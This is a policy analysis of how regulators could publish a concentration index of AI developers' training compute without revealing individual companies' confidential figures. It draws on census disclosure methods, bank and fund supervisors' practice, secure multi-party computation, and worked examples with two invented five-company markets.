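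Webb and colleagues measure how far apart two values are by the difference between their square roots. Under this rule, if an outsider could confuse 100 workers with 110, they could also confuse 10,000 with about 10,100. The larger establishment's range is wider in number of workers, but it is only about 1% of the workforce, compared with 10% for the smaller one. Webb and colleagues prefer this to equal relative protection because it makes the statistics more accurate. This suits large surveys, but in Market B it would give the leader about an eighth of the smallest company's relative protection.

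In April 2023, the Census Bureau (2023) proposed per-record differential privacy for the 2022 edition of County Business Patterns. Its *Demonstration Tables for New Differential Privacy Methodology for Disclosure Avoidance* omitted negative estimates and any whose random error was at least as large as the estimate. The Bureau's methodology page still described the old multiplicative factors when the 2026 order made the page out of date, so the new method apparently never replaced them.

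The HHI would have posed an extra problem because it is not a simple sum. The Census Bureau developed the new method with the company Tumult Labs, and in a presentation of that work Beckom, Caruso and Sexton (2023) listed methods for "functions of the data other than sums" as research still to be done. A regulator can calculate an HHI from two sums, the total of the companies' sizes and the total of their squares, but squaring makes skewed data more skewed. In Market B the leader is 70 times the size of the smallest company, so its square is 4,900 times as large.

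### Synthetic business data

An office can also publish invented records that resemble the real ones. The best-known American example for businesses is the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which Satkartar Kinney and colleagues described in 2011. The original database has more than 20 million establishment records going back to 1976. The researchers fitted statistical models to these records and used the models to generate new values for employment, payroll, and each establishment's opening and closing years.

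Users can study individual rows of the synthetic file, but they can't be certain that a pattern is real, because the file contains only relationships that the models capture. The size of the error depends on the question. As a check, researchers could ask the Census Bureau to rerun their analysis on the confidential records. The file also does not show which establishments belong to the same company, so users can't calculate companies' market shares from it.

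The 2026 order may still allow some modelled data. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM 2026) reports that methods such as imputation, which fills gaps in the data with estimates, remain possible.

A model fitted to data on five AI developers would have only five records to learn from. If it reproduced them closely, the market leader's synthetic record would reveal the real one. Otherwise, the synthetic HHI would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

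### What could work for Markets A and B

The table sets out the results for a single publication, with all errors in points on the 10,000-point scale.

| Method | Typical error, Market A | Typical error, Market B | Usable figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 11,300 | 11,300 | No: the noise exceeds the scale |
| Factors of 0.9 or 1.1 | 110 | 270 | Market A, after checking the draw; Market B's leader remains exposed |
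| Size protected within a factor of 1.1, ε = 1 | 350 | 350 | Both, if rough sizes need no protection |
| Per-record differential privacy, *b* = 100 | 140 | 140 | No: the leader has almost no protection |
| Synthetic data | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | No |

Protecting size within a factor is the best of these methods for Market B, where the simple multiplicative factors protect the leader too little. Readers could tell that the index is probably nearer 5,000 than 3,000, about as much as they would learn from rounding to the nearest 1,000. Rounding is easier to explain, but it would let the second company work out that the leader's share was at most 70.7 percent, barely above the true 70. With the noisy figure, the upper limit it could work out would typically be several points higher.

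## How bank supervisors publish aggregates from confidential returns

Bank supervisors collect figures at least as sensitive as an AI developer's training compute, and they have published statistics based on them for decades. Unlike the AI Office, they usually work under a law that expressly allows publishing such statistics.

### The aggregate clauses

The Capital Requirements Directive is the main EU law on bank supervision. Its Article 53, reproduced in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, allows supervisors to disclose confidential information only "in summary or aggregate form, such that individual credit institutions cannot be identified", with exceptions for criminal cases and bankrupt banks.

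Under section 348 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator generally may not disclose confidential information about a business unless both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns agree. But information does not count as confidential if it is summarised so that it is "not possible to ascertain from it information relating to any particular person".

The UK wording suits a market of five companies better than the EU wording does. The EU test is whether a reader can identify a bank, which makes sense when hundreds of banks could be behind a total. Everyone can already identify the leading AI developers, so an HHI could pass the EU test because it names nobody, or fail because readers know which companies it covers. The UK test depends on what readers can find out about a company, so a regulator would have to calculate what a statistic reveals. In the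 invented Market B, the second company can use the exact HHI to work out that the leader's share is between 69.7 and 70.1 percent, which plainly fails. Market A is harder to judge, because a range of 31.5 to 42.0 percent is still some information about the leader. On a very strict reading, the UK clause would block almost every statistic about a small market.

The EU banking clause lets supervisors disclose confidential information in aggregate form, while the UK clause treats a proper aggregate as not confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act has no exception for aggregates, so anyone who wants the AI Office to publish a concentration figure has to argue, as in the UK, that the figure is not confidential.

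EU lawmakers used similar wording in the directive on failing banks and asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to explain what that wording requires. The EBA's *Guidelines on the provision of information in summary or collective form* (2016) list three ways officials may disclose confidential information: in carrying out their functions under the directive, in a summary that identifies no institution, or with prior consent. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives anyone the task of explaining when a statistic is anonymous enough.

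Article 143 of the Capital Requirements Directive, cited by the National Bank of Romania, also requires EU banking supervisors to publish aggregate statistics on the national banking sector, on credit, market and operational risk, and on supervisory measures. The secrecy rule still limits what these statistics may reveal, but supervisors cannot use it to justify publishing nothing.

### Baumeister and the age of information

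The leading case on what a financial supervisor must keep secret is *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2018. Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme and became insolvent in 2005. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, refused his request for a special audit report, the auditors' reports, and BaFin's internal documents and correspondence about the company.

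The German courts disagreed about how much of the file was secret. A court in Hesse held that BaFin could withhold only business secrets, which it had to identify one by one, and other people's personal data. The Federal Administrative Court thought this too narrow and asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the secrecy rule in the 2004 directive on investment firms. The secrecy rule in the Capital Requirements Directive has very similar wording.

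The Court of Justice rejected the idea that everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. Information is confidential only if it meets two conditions:

1. it is not public;
2. its disclosure is likely to harm the interests of the person who supplied it or of someone else, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system.

The last part of the second condition gives supervisors an argument that does not depend on trade secrets. The Court accepted that supervision works only if companies and authorities trust that confidential information will stay confidential. An AI regulator could argue that publishing even a harmless figure would make developers less candid, but it would have to show that this was likely.

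Authorities must judge whether information is confidential as of the date someone requests it, not the date the company filed it. The Court also applied much the same rule as the one in the Commission's guidance on merger decisions, under which a business secret normally loses its protection after five years unless the company shows that it is still essential. This rule does not cover information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

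If courts applied the same rule to the AI Act, the age of information would start to affect its protection in August 2030, five years after developers' first duties began. A compute figure for a model from 2025 would then probably no longer be protected as a business secret, but an account of how the AI Office chooses which companies to investigate might stay confidential.

The Baumeister judgment left national lawmakers free to protect a supervisor's whole file or to open its non-confidential parts, and it did not create a right of access to supervisors' files. It did affect how BaFin handles requests. BaFin's *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG* (2020), a guidance sheet for its staff, tells the department that holds a file to decide on confidentiality document by document in most cases, and suggests an index that records each decision.

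### Confidential supervisory information in the United States

American bank regulators keep examination reports, ratings and related correspondence secret as "confidential supervisory information". The material belongs to the agency, and even the bank it concerns generally cannot publish it without permission. The federal Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for reports on the examination and condition of financial institutions.

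The agencies nevertheless publish totals based on the secret ratings. Each quarter, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, reports the number and combined assets of "problem banks", those with one of the two worst ratings, without naming them.

These totals can reveal a good deal about individual banks. In the last quarter of 2021, the number of problem banks fell from 46 to 44, but their combined assets rose from about $51 billion to $170 billion. At least one large bank had almost certainly joined the list. Because every bank's total assets are public, outsiders could draw up a short list of candidates, but they could not tell which bank it was. The FDIC could have prevented this by publishing only the number of banks, but that would have hidden how serious the problem had become.

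### The ECB's concentration indicators

Every year, the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the share of bank assets held by the five largest banks (CR5) and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) as measures of concentration for each EU country. According to the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026), CR5 ranged from 34.37 to 95.2 percent at the end of 2025, with an EU average of 69.33 percent. In earlier years, Greece, Cyprus and the Baltic states were near the top of the range.

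National central banks calculate the figures from the balance sheets that banks in their country report, then send them to the ECB. The figures include the local subsidiaries and branches of foreign banks, so a Swedish bank's subsidiary in Estonia counts as an Estonian bank. They therefore describe each country's market rather than the size of international groups.

With a CR5 of 95.2 percent, the largest bank's share could be anywhere from 19 to about 95 percent. If that country also had a published HHI of, say, 2,300, the methods used earlier for Markets A and B would put the share between 25.5 and 38.8 percent. A rival bank could narrow the range further by subtracting its own share.

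EU law formally protects individual banks against such calculations. The regulation on the ECB's statistics treats information as confidential if it allows someone to identify a reporting bank, directly or by deduction, and so learn its individual data. Authorities must consider the means an outsider might reasonably use to do this. This is close to the intruder test that statistical offices apply, and on a strict reading it could rule out publishing an HHI for a country with very few banks.

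The indicators add little to what a rival can already find out. Banks in the EU have to publish annual accounts, which show total assets, so anyone can estimate a bank's share by dividing its assets by the country's total. The share is approximate because a group's accounts often include foreign business, and a foreign bank's branch may not publish a full balance sheet of its own. But for most large banks, the ECB's HHI mainly saves readers the work of collecting the accounts.

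The ECB's example is therefore a weak precedent for AI compute. The ECB can publish an HHI for a very concentrated market mostly because the market shares behind it are not secret.

### Form PF and private funds

American private funds are a closer match because much of what they report is not public. These funds, which include hedge funds and private equity funds, raise money without offering shares to the general public. Since 2012, larger fund managers have reported on them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a confidential return called Form PF. A manager must file if it is registered with the SEC and has at least $150 million in private fund assets.

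The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) covers 4,002 managers with 54,206 funds in the second quarter of 2025. Only authorised staff can see the Form PF returns, and a committee of senior staff oversees access. Since 2015 the SEC has published quarterly statistics from the returns, which now fill more than 140 tables. The figures are typically at least six months old when they appear.

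Before publication, SEC staff aggregate, round or mask the data, showing masked figures as three asterisks. The SEC says it does this to avoid revealing a manager's proprietary information, but it gives no minimum number of funds and no dominance limit. Keeping the limits secret has the same advantage here as it does for the Census Bureau's p% rule.

#### Measures of concentration

The SEC publishes the combined share of the largest 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 hedge funds rather than an HHI. The table shows some of these shares for the second quarter of 2025.

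| Measure | Top 10 (%) | Top 25 (%) | Top 100 (%) | Top 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets | 8.2 | 13.6 | 27.4 | 55.1 |
| Gross assets | 20.2 | 31.8 | 50.4 | 71.5 |
| Borrowing | 36.1 | 53.9 | 78.9 | 94.0 |
| Derivatives | 42.4 | 59.0 | 82.5 | 96.3 |

Each row ranks the funds separately, so the ten largest borrowers need not be the ten funds with the most assets. The industry looks five times as concentrated by derivatives as by net assets. An AI regulator could face a similar choice between compute, revenue and users as measures, and publishing only one might mislead readers badly.

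These ratios protect the largest fund fairly well. The ten largest holders of derivatives hold 42.4 percent of the total. The next 15 hold 16.6 percent, an average of 1.1 percent each, so each of the top ten must hold at least that much. The largest fund could therefore hold anywhere from 4.2 to 32.4 percent. The SEC can use such ratios because there are nearly 10,000 hedge funds, whereas in a market of five companies the share of the top ten would always be 100 percent.

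The rankings also count funds, not the companies that manage them. One company can manage several of the largest funds, so control of the industry may be more concentrated than the table suggests.

#### How masking works with fewer respondents

Masking becomes much more common as the number of managers falls. The SEC breaks down the ownership of funds into 14 types of investor, such as pension plans and insurers. For the 2,113 largest hedge funds, run by 620 managers, it published all 14 figures. For the 50 liquidity funds (which resemble money market funds) run by 22 large managers, it masked seven of the 14. Those seven types of investor together owned roughly a quarter of the funds' net assets.

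A breakdown of AI developers' data would presumably have even more gaps, because it would cover only about a quarter as many companies as there are large liquidity fund managers.

#### Figures that the masks fail to hide

The SEC's tables contain several examples of the differencing problem. In *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025, staff masked the dollar value of derivatives held by securitized asset funds, which invest in packaged loans and other debts. But the same publication shows that these derivatives equaled 0.9 percent of the funds' net assets, which were $406 billion, so a reader can calculate that the masked value was about $3.7 billion.

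Staff masked the derivatives figures for both securitized asset funds and liquidity funds, perhaps to prevent anyone from finding either figure by subtraction. Subtracting the unmasked rows from the total leaves about $4 billion for the two kinds of fund together, so the liquidity funds must have held very little, and the masking largely fails to hide either figure. This probably hurts nobody, since there were more than 3,000 securitized asset funds, unless one of them held nearly all the derivatives.

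Readers can also use figures from other quarters to estimate a masked value. The SEC sorts foreign-based hedge funds that invest in shares by four strategies, and it usually masks the figures for two of them, "market neutral" and "short bias". For the last quarter of 2024 it published both figures, $147 billion for market neutral and $5 billion for short bias. Two quarters later it masked them again, but subtracting the other rows from the total gave $182 billion for the two combined. If short-bias funds still had about $5 billion, market-neutral funds had about $177 billion.

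Revisions to published aggregates can also give clues about individual filers. Managers can amend old returns, and some file late. The SEC first reported 2,076 large hedge funds for the first quarter of 2025, with derivatives of $18,279 billion. Its next release raised these figures to 2,083 funds and $18,686 billion. The difference is the net effect of late returns, amended returns and any corrections by SEC staff, so with thousands of funds it is hard to attribute to any one of them. With five AI developers, a revised HHI might well reflect one company's correction, and rivals could learn about that company from the change.

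#### A second agency with the same data

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, also receives the returns. Its *Hedge Fund Monitor* website covers only hedge funds with at least $500 million in net assets whose manager has at least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets. The OFR follows the SEC's masking practice and leaves the masked values blank.

Coordination between the agencies matters because readers can compare their figures. If the SEC masked a number that the OFR published, the mask would be useless. The AI Office and the American states could have the same problem if they published statistics about the same developers without consulting one another.

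The OFR also limits the influence of extreme values on some of its aggregates, a technique called winsorizing. This makes sense for thousands of funds, where an extreme value may be a filing error. In Market B, it would remove the leader's lead over the second company, which is what readers want to know about. If the regulator reduced the leader's 70 units to the second company's 22, the HHI would fall from 5,414 to 3,691.

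#### Are the statistics useful?

Officials have used the published tables for at least one analysis that once required the confidential returns. In 2024, the council of US regulators that monitors risks to the financial system used an SEC analysis of Form PF data in its annual report. The SEC says the council updated that analysis the following year using the public statistics. Investors, fund managers and the trade press also follow the releases.

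The coverage may soon shrink because the CFTC and SEC (2026), which issue Form PF, have proposed raising its reporting thresholds and dropping some questions. The law firm note *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting* (Debevoise, 2026) welcomes the lighter burden on managers and explains that the proposal would bring the form closer to its purpose of monitoring systemic risk. Higher thresholds would also make comparisons with earlier years harder, as a change to the AI Act's compute threshold would.

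### Minimum counts and dominance

In their supervisory statistics, the ECB and the EBA generally withhold a country's figures if fewer than three banks contribute to them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which compiles statistics from central banks around the world, leaves much of the decision about what to publish to those central banks. They tell it which of their figures are free to publish and which are restricted or confidential.

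The BIS has also published HHIs for parts of the over-the-counter derivatives market, where banks and other dealers trade directly with each other and with customers. These HHIs are a better precedent for AI than the ECB's indicators, because a dealer's accounts do not normally show its share of each market. But they are calculated from dozens of dealers' figures, and most have been far below Market A's 2,750.

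Requiring at least three contributors offers AI developers little protection, since Markets A and B both meet that minimum. An AI regulator would also need to apply a dominance test to the finished index, like the one modelled on the p% rule. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods for pooling banks' exposures without showing them to anyone, but the published result would still need a dominance test.

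### Publishing figures by named bank

Supervisors avoid the problem for much of their data by publishing each bank's figures under its own name. Every insured bank in the United States files a quarterly "call report" with its balance sheet, income and bad loans. The regulators publish all of it except a few confidential items.

The FDIC goes further and publishes the deposits at every branch of every insured bank once a year. Anyone can use these data to calculate an HHI for a single town, as competition authorities do when two banks want to merge. Publishing an HHI for a town with only three banks would normally risk revealing their shares, but the FDIC's data already make those shares public.

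Stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession, are more sensitive because they contain a supervisor's judgement. In May 2009, the Federal Reserve published results for 19 large banks by name and announced that ten of them needed about $75 billion in new capital in total. It has published results for individual banks every year since 2012. EU law also makes an exception to bank secrecy for stress tests, and the EBA publishes each bank's results.

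#### Did it do harm?

The evidence on stress tests is mostly reassuring. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around the 2009 test and found that investors had already worked out which banks lacked capital, but not how much each one lacked. In a 2017 article, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that the results of later tests gave investors new information. They found no sign that analysts did less of their own research as a result.

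Those findings have limits. The US government had promised in 2009 to provide capital to any large bank that could not raise it privately, so a bad result did not mean failure. Regulators also knew in advance that they would publish the results, which may have affected how they designed the tests. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the 2011 European test but had to be rescued within three months, a case in which the harm came from a misleading result rather than from the disclosure of confidential information.

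In 1932, Congress began to release the names of new borrowers from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government lender that had been lending to troubled banks in secret. A 2018 article by Sriya Anbil compared the named banks with others whose loans stayed secret. The named banks lost more deposits, because customers took the loan as a sign of weakness.

The Federal Reserve now has to name the banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility, but only after about two years. By then, disclosing the loan is unlikely to cause a run on the bank, but would still help anyone checking whether the Federal Reserve had lent fairly.

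Naming companies can also harm their customers. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing individual companies' prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard attributed this to the published figures, which made it easier for a few producers to avoid undercutting each other. Annual compute totals are much less useful for fixing prices, but the case suggests that publishing detailed, recent data on a few competitors is risky.

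### What carries over to AI

The legal wording is the easiest part to borrow. Lawmakers could add a clause to Article 78 under which a statistic is not confidential if nobody can use it to work out a particular company's data. For the clause to work, they would also have to limit how closely a statistic may let someone estimate that data, or appoint someone to decide, as they did with the EBA.

Delay would also work for AI developers. A six-month wait like the SEC's would give limited protection, since a six-month-old compute figure may still be useful to a rival. A two-year wait would protect most companies better, because they would usually have replaced the models concerned by then. An old HHI could still show whether the industry had become more concentrated over several years, but it would not help a competition authority much in reviewing a current merger.

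AI regulators have fewer companies' data to combine than financial regulators do. The SEC's top-ten ratios depend on thousands of funds, and half of one breakdown was left blank even with 22 managers. Rewording a law would not increase the number of AI developers.

AI developers do not publish the equivalent of a bank's balance sheet. Some are private and publish no full accounts, while the largest listed companies may not separate their AI revenue from the rest. Neither kind has to disclose in its accounts how much compute each model used. An AI regulator's HHI could therefore give rivals their first reliable evidence of the leading developer's share, whereas a bank's rivals usually have evidence of its share before the ECB publishes anything.

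The reasons for secrecy also differ. Bank supervisors worry most about runs, in which depositors withdraw their money on a rumour of weakness and can make a sound bank fail. AI developers have no depositors, so a low market share or a bad incident record is less likely to make one fail suddenly. Their better arguments for secrecy are that rivals could copy a successful strategy and that attackers could use details of security failures. The deposits lost in 1932 and the banks' survival after their stress-test results were published are not evidence for or against either argument.

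## Ways to release an AI concentration measure, compared

A regulator that has five developers' compute figures can choose how precise a figure to publish, how soon to publish it, and how broad a market it covers. The main risk is still that the second-largest company works out the leader's share.

If the second company knows the market total, it can calculate a range for the largest share among the other four companies before the regulator publishes anything else. In Market A the second company has 25 percent, so the largest of the other four has between 18.8 percent, a quarter of the remainder, and 75 percent, all of it. In Market B the range is 19.5 to 78 percent. The useful test of a release is how far it narrows these ranges.

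### The releases on Markets A and B

The table shows what the second company could infer about the leader's share from each release. The last column applies the European Commission's ten-point standard for protecting business secrets.

| Release | Market A (%) | Market B (%) | What the public learns | Range of ten points or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market total only | 18.8–75 | 19.5–78 | Size of the market | Both |
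| Exact HHI | 31.5–42.0 | 69.7–70.1 | 2,750 and 5,414 | Market A only |
| HHI to the nearest 1,000 | 25.0–51.9 | 61.1–70.7 | 3,000 and 5,000 | Market A; B just misses |
| Bands of 2,000 points | 18.8–57.2 | 54.4–74.2 | 2,000–4,000 and 4,000–6,000 | Both |
| "Above 2,500" | 25.0–75 | 25.9–78 | The same for both markets | Both |
| "Above 1,800" | 18.8–75 | 19.5–78 | Nothing new | Both |
| Direction of change | No fixed range | No fixed range | Whether concentration rose or fell | Usually |
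| Exact HHI, two years late | 31.5–42.0, two years ago | 69.7–70.1, two years ago | History | Depends on how far shares have moved |
| Ranking of the two markets | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | B is more concentrated than A | Both |

A test modelled on the p% rule is stricter. With *p* at 15, the rounded index and the bands pass in Market A, where the exact index failed. In Market B every release fails, because even the total alone fails. A regulator that followed this test would have to withhold the total so that the second company could not calculate its own share.

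#### An exact index with many companies

California already publishes exact HHIs based on confidential bids. The state and Québec hold joint auctions of greenhouse gas allowances, and the California Air Resources Board's *August 2026 Joint Auction #48 Summary Results Report* (2026) gives an HHI of 469 for current allowances and 1,043 for allowances dated 2029. It also gives the total sold and names more than 90 companies and agencies that qualified to bid. The board says the report balances transparency with protecting bidders' market positions.

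That balance is easier to strike with so many bidders. From an HHI of 469, an outsider can infer only that the largest buyer took between 4.7 and 21.7 percent. But a buyer that took 20 percent could work out that no rival took more than 8.3 percent. The auctions show that a California agency can publish an HHI routinely, but they don't show that it could safely publish one for five companies.

#### Rounding and bands

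A band protects a company better than an exact figure does, by an amount that depends on where in the band the true index lies. Market B's index of 5,414 is near the top of the interval that rounds to 5,000, so the second company's upper limit of 70.7 percent is close to the true 70 percent. The wider band leaves an upper limit of 74.2 percent.

The band's edges also have to suit the number of companies. "Above 1,800" implies only that the largest company has at least 18 percent of the market, and in a market of five it must have at least 20 percent anyway. The California Air Resources Board's *Cap-and-Trade Program Data Dashboard* marks an older threshold of 2,500 for "highly concentrated". That threshold would give readers some information about a market of five, but it would not distinguish Market A from Market B, because both are above it.

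Bands can reveal more when the index moves from one band to another. Suppose the published band rises from 2,000–4,000 to 4,000–6,000 in a year when the second company saw almost no change in the market. That company can conclude that the index is close to 4,000, which is nearly as good as an exact figure. Publishing every three years would make it rarer for the band to change when the market has barely changed.

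#### Direction of change

A regulator could publish only whether concentration had risen or fallen. In the auctions, for example, both indexes fell between May and August 2026. The *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026), from Québec's environment ministry (MELCCFP), gives the May figures as 488 and 1,151.

In Market A, the second company learns little about the leader from the direction of the index's change. The index rises by 42 points if the leader takes one percentage point from the third company and by 32 if the third company takes one from the fifth, and the second company cannot tell these cases apart from the direction alone. It learns more in Market B. If its own share has stayed at 22 percent and the index has risen, the leader cannot have lost as much as one percentage point, because changes in the three small companies' shares could not raise the index enough to offset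 that loss.

The public learns whether concentration rose or fell but not its level, so readers cannot tell whether the market now looks like Market A or Market B. Small changes may reflect revised compute estimates, so the regulator would need a category for "roughly unchanged".

#### Delay, wider ratios and rankings

Delaying publication doesn't stop a rival from calculating the leader's share, but it makes the result less useful because it is out of date. If shares can move by ten points in either direction during a two-year delay, the second company in Market B can tell only that the leader's current share is between about 60 and 80 percent. Delay works badly if the leader's share is stable.

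A concentration ratio that covers more companies requires a market with more companies in it. The rule calls for at least three companies inside the ratio and three outside, but in a market of five, CR3 leaves out only two and CR4 only one, while CR5 is always 100. If the regulator added 15 smaller providers with 4 percent of compute between them, CR5 would be 96 and would meet the rule, with five companies inside and 15 outside. The second company would learn almost nothing about the leader, but the public could not tell the two markets apart, because CR5 would be 96 in both.

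The ranking that Griffiths and colleagues suggest for industries would work for AI only if the regulator could sort the filings into several markets, such as language models, image models and coding tools. A ranking of Markets A and B alone would reveal only which is more concentrated, but publishing an exact figure with it would increase the risk. If Market A's index of 2,750 were public, the second-largest company in Market B could infer that its market's leader had a share of at least 32.3 percent, still well below the true 70 percent.

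#### Choosing the release in advance

The regulator should choose the form of the release and the edges of any bands before it sees the figures, and keep to them. If it published the exact HHI when the market looked like A and a band when it looked like B, readers would soon learn that a band means dominance. *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, describes the same problem in databases that block risky queries. If the system uses the data to decide whether to block a query, the block reveals something about the data.

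### Computing a figure without pooling the data

The AI Office can request every provider's compute documentation, so it can calculate an index of training compute itself. Different organizations hold other useful data. Cloud companies know who owns and rents the chips, developers know their user numbers, and several governments receive incident reports. Secure multi-party computation lets these organizations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

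#### Three numbers

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose companies X, Y and Z used 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. They agree to keep only the last four digits of every sum. Each company splits its number into three pieces, choosing two at random and setting the third so that the last four digits of the pieces' sum match its number.

| Company (secret number) | Piece for X | Piece for Y | Piece for Z | Sum, last four digits |
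|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (50) | 3,120 | 4,875 | 2,055 | 0050 |
| Y (30) | 6,410 | 1,250 | 2,370 | 0030 |
| Z (20) | 905 | 7,700 | 1,415 | 0020 |
| **Column sum, last four digits** | 0435 | 3825 | 5840 | **0100** |

Each company keeps one of its three pieces and sends one to each rival. It then adds up the pieces in its column and announces the sum. The three announced sums add up to 10,100, whose last four digits give the true total, 100. The pieces that X received from Y and Z are random numbers, so X cannot work out either secret from them.

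The companies then repeat the procedure with their squares, 2,500, 900 and 400, and get 3,800. The HHI, as a fraction, is the sum of squares divided by the square of the total:

HHI = 3,800 / 100² = 0.38

Nobody has seen anyone else's input, but Y now knows the total, the sum of squares and its own 30 units. As in the earlier example with three companies, it can calculate that its rivals used 50 and 20. This is possible even though the cryptography worked perfectly, because secure computation hides the inputs but doesn't limit what people can infer from the result.

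#### The proposal for banks

After the financial crisis, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed this kind of calculation for financial companies. The public would see totals, such as the borrowing of all hedge funds, while each company kept its positions secret. In this version, each pair of companies exchanges random numbers. Each company adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts those it gave, and publishes the result. The random numbers cancel out when everyone's results are added.

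They illustrated the method with the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, and noted that computing an HHI takes two runs. They also wrote that such measures cannot be "reverse-engineered" to reveal an individual company's data. That is true of the masked numbers, but after two runs with only three banks, each bank could work out the other two banks' loans.

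Their guarantee assumes that nobody cheats or colludes. They argued that companies would have little reason to lie, since their data stay private, but the example above suggests otherwise. If Y entered 10 instead of 30, the total would be 80, the sum of squares 3,000 and the published HHI 4,688. Y could correct both sums and find the true HHI of 3,800, while its rivals would be misled. Flood and colleagues list false inputs among the problems that secure computation cannot prevent. Abbe and colleagues rely on inspections and penalties, so some authority must still be able to see the inputs.

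#### Several regulators

Flood and colleagues suggest that national supervisors could use secure computation to calculate HHIs for cross-border markets while each keeps its own files. For AI, this would be harder if one company's compute were split between two regulators' files. If one regulator has 30 units on record for a company and another has 20 others, the squares of these figures add up to 1,300, but the square of the company's total of 50 is 2,500. The regulators would have to match companies across their files and securely multiply the two figures, which is more complex than a secure sum.

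The parties could also program the calculation to output only a band, since in principle they can compute any precisely specified function. With five inputs, this should require only a modest amount of computation. Nobody, including the regulators, would then have to see the exact index, though the result would still reveal whatever can be inferred from the band.

Full differential privacy does not work for an HHI, so Flood and colleagues proposed hiding only changes up to a fixed amount in one company's figures, perhaps the size of the 100th-largest bank. The AI market has no equivalent of that bank. In Market B, an amount of 7 units would hide changes of up to 10 percent in the leader's figure, but it is more than the third company's entire compute.

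#### The Boston wage-gap study

Boston has used secure computation for about a decade to measure pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method:

1. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals.
2. It sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party.
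3. The third party adds up all the employers' random numbers and sends the university only the sum.
4. The university subtracts that sum and gets the combined pay total.

The employers have to trust that the university and the third party will not compare their data, because together they could unmask every employer.

Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the latest round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. The gender gap in base pay fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Massachusetts chose the university to build a similar platform for the whole state, under a law that requires employers with 100 or more employees to submit data.

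The study is good evidence that organisations will contribute sensitive data if nobody else sees it, but weak evidence about AI concentration. An average over 101 employers reveals little about any one of them. Participation is also voluntary, and the participating employers account for about 11 percent of the area's employees. A concentration index would be nearly useless if the largest AI developer declined to take part.

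### Routes that do not depend on a safe statistic

#### Consent

A regulator could ask the exposed companies to waive confidentiality. In Market B, publishing the exact HHI would expose the two largest companies. The leader knows its own share is 70 percent, so it could work out that the second company's share is between 20.7 and 22.2 percent. The regulator would need waivers from both, and probably from the three small companies as well if it promised confidentiality to everyone.

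Asking for consent lets each company judge the harm to itself. But a dominant company that expects an investigation has the most reason to refuse. If the regulator announced that one company had refused, readers would probably guess which. If it published the other four companies' figures next to the total, readers could calculate the missing one.

#### Researchers in a secure room

A regulator could open the filings to approved researchers in a secure room, as the Census Bureau does with its business data. Griffiths and colleagues describe the "Five Safes", a framework that many data facilities in Britain and elsewhere use. It covers the data, the people, the project, the setting and the outputs.

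The last of these restricts what researchers could publish about AI developers. They could see all five compute figures, but a checker would still have to block the exact HHI for Market B. As outsiders, the researchers could test whether the regulator had calculated its band correctly, whether companies had estimated compute in comparable ways, and whether a different definition of the market would change the result. They could then publish their conclusions without the figures.

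Finding suitable people may be difficult, because experts move between research, government and the companies. Singer and colleagues record that one member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify* is now at Anthropic and one adviser is now at OpenAI. A secure-room scheme would need a waiting period before researchers could join a developer, or at least a rule like the EU's, which requires advisers in AI proceedings to report any such move for three years.

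#### Confidential briefings

Officials could give exact figures to legislators or a competition authority in private. The recipients could then act on the full data instead of a range. Rivals would learn nothing unless someone leaked the figures, and the public would learn nothing directly.

Competition authorities are better suited than legislators to receive a confidential concentration measure. They routinely handle business secrets, can demand revenue and user data that AI regulators lack, and often end a case with a public document. The European Commission, for example, publishes a version of each antitrust decision after companies have asked for redactions. Legislators can change the law, but there are more of them and they are less used to keeping such data secret. A band, which gives a range instead of the exact figure, would often be enough for them.

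#### Publication by named company

Lawmakers could require each developer to publish its own training compute. As with named banks' figures, this would leave nothing to infer, and anyone could calculate and check the HHI. Bommasani and colleagues support the general approach, writing that transparency begins with requiring industry to publish information about its systems.

It would also do the companies the most harm. A milder version would let each company publish a range, or publish the exact figure two years after the model's release. With named ranges of ten points, readers could place Market B's leader at 65 to 75 percent, for example. The second company would learn much less than from the exact HHI, and the public would learn more than from a band because it would know which company led.

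### The legal changes in Brussels and Sacramento

| Route | Brussels | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic on compute | Probably none for data already held; a clause on aggregates would remove the doubt | A duty to file compute, and a wider yearly report |
| Secure computation | A power to make companies take part | The same |
| Consent | None | None to publish; a new exemption to keep volunteered data secret |
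| Secure room | A right of access for researchers, with a duty of secrecy | The same, plus a duty to file compute |
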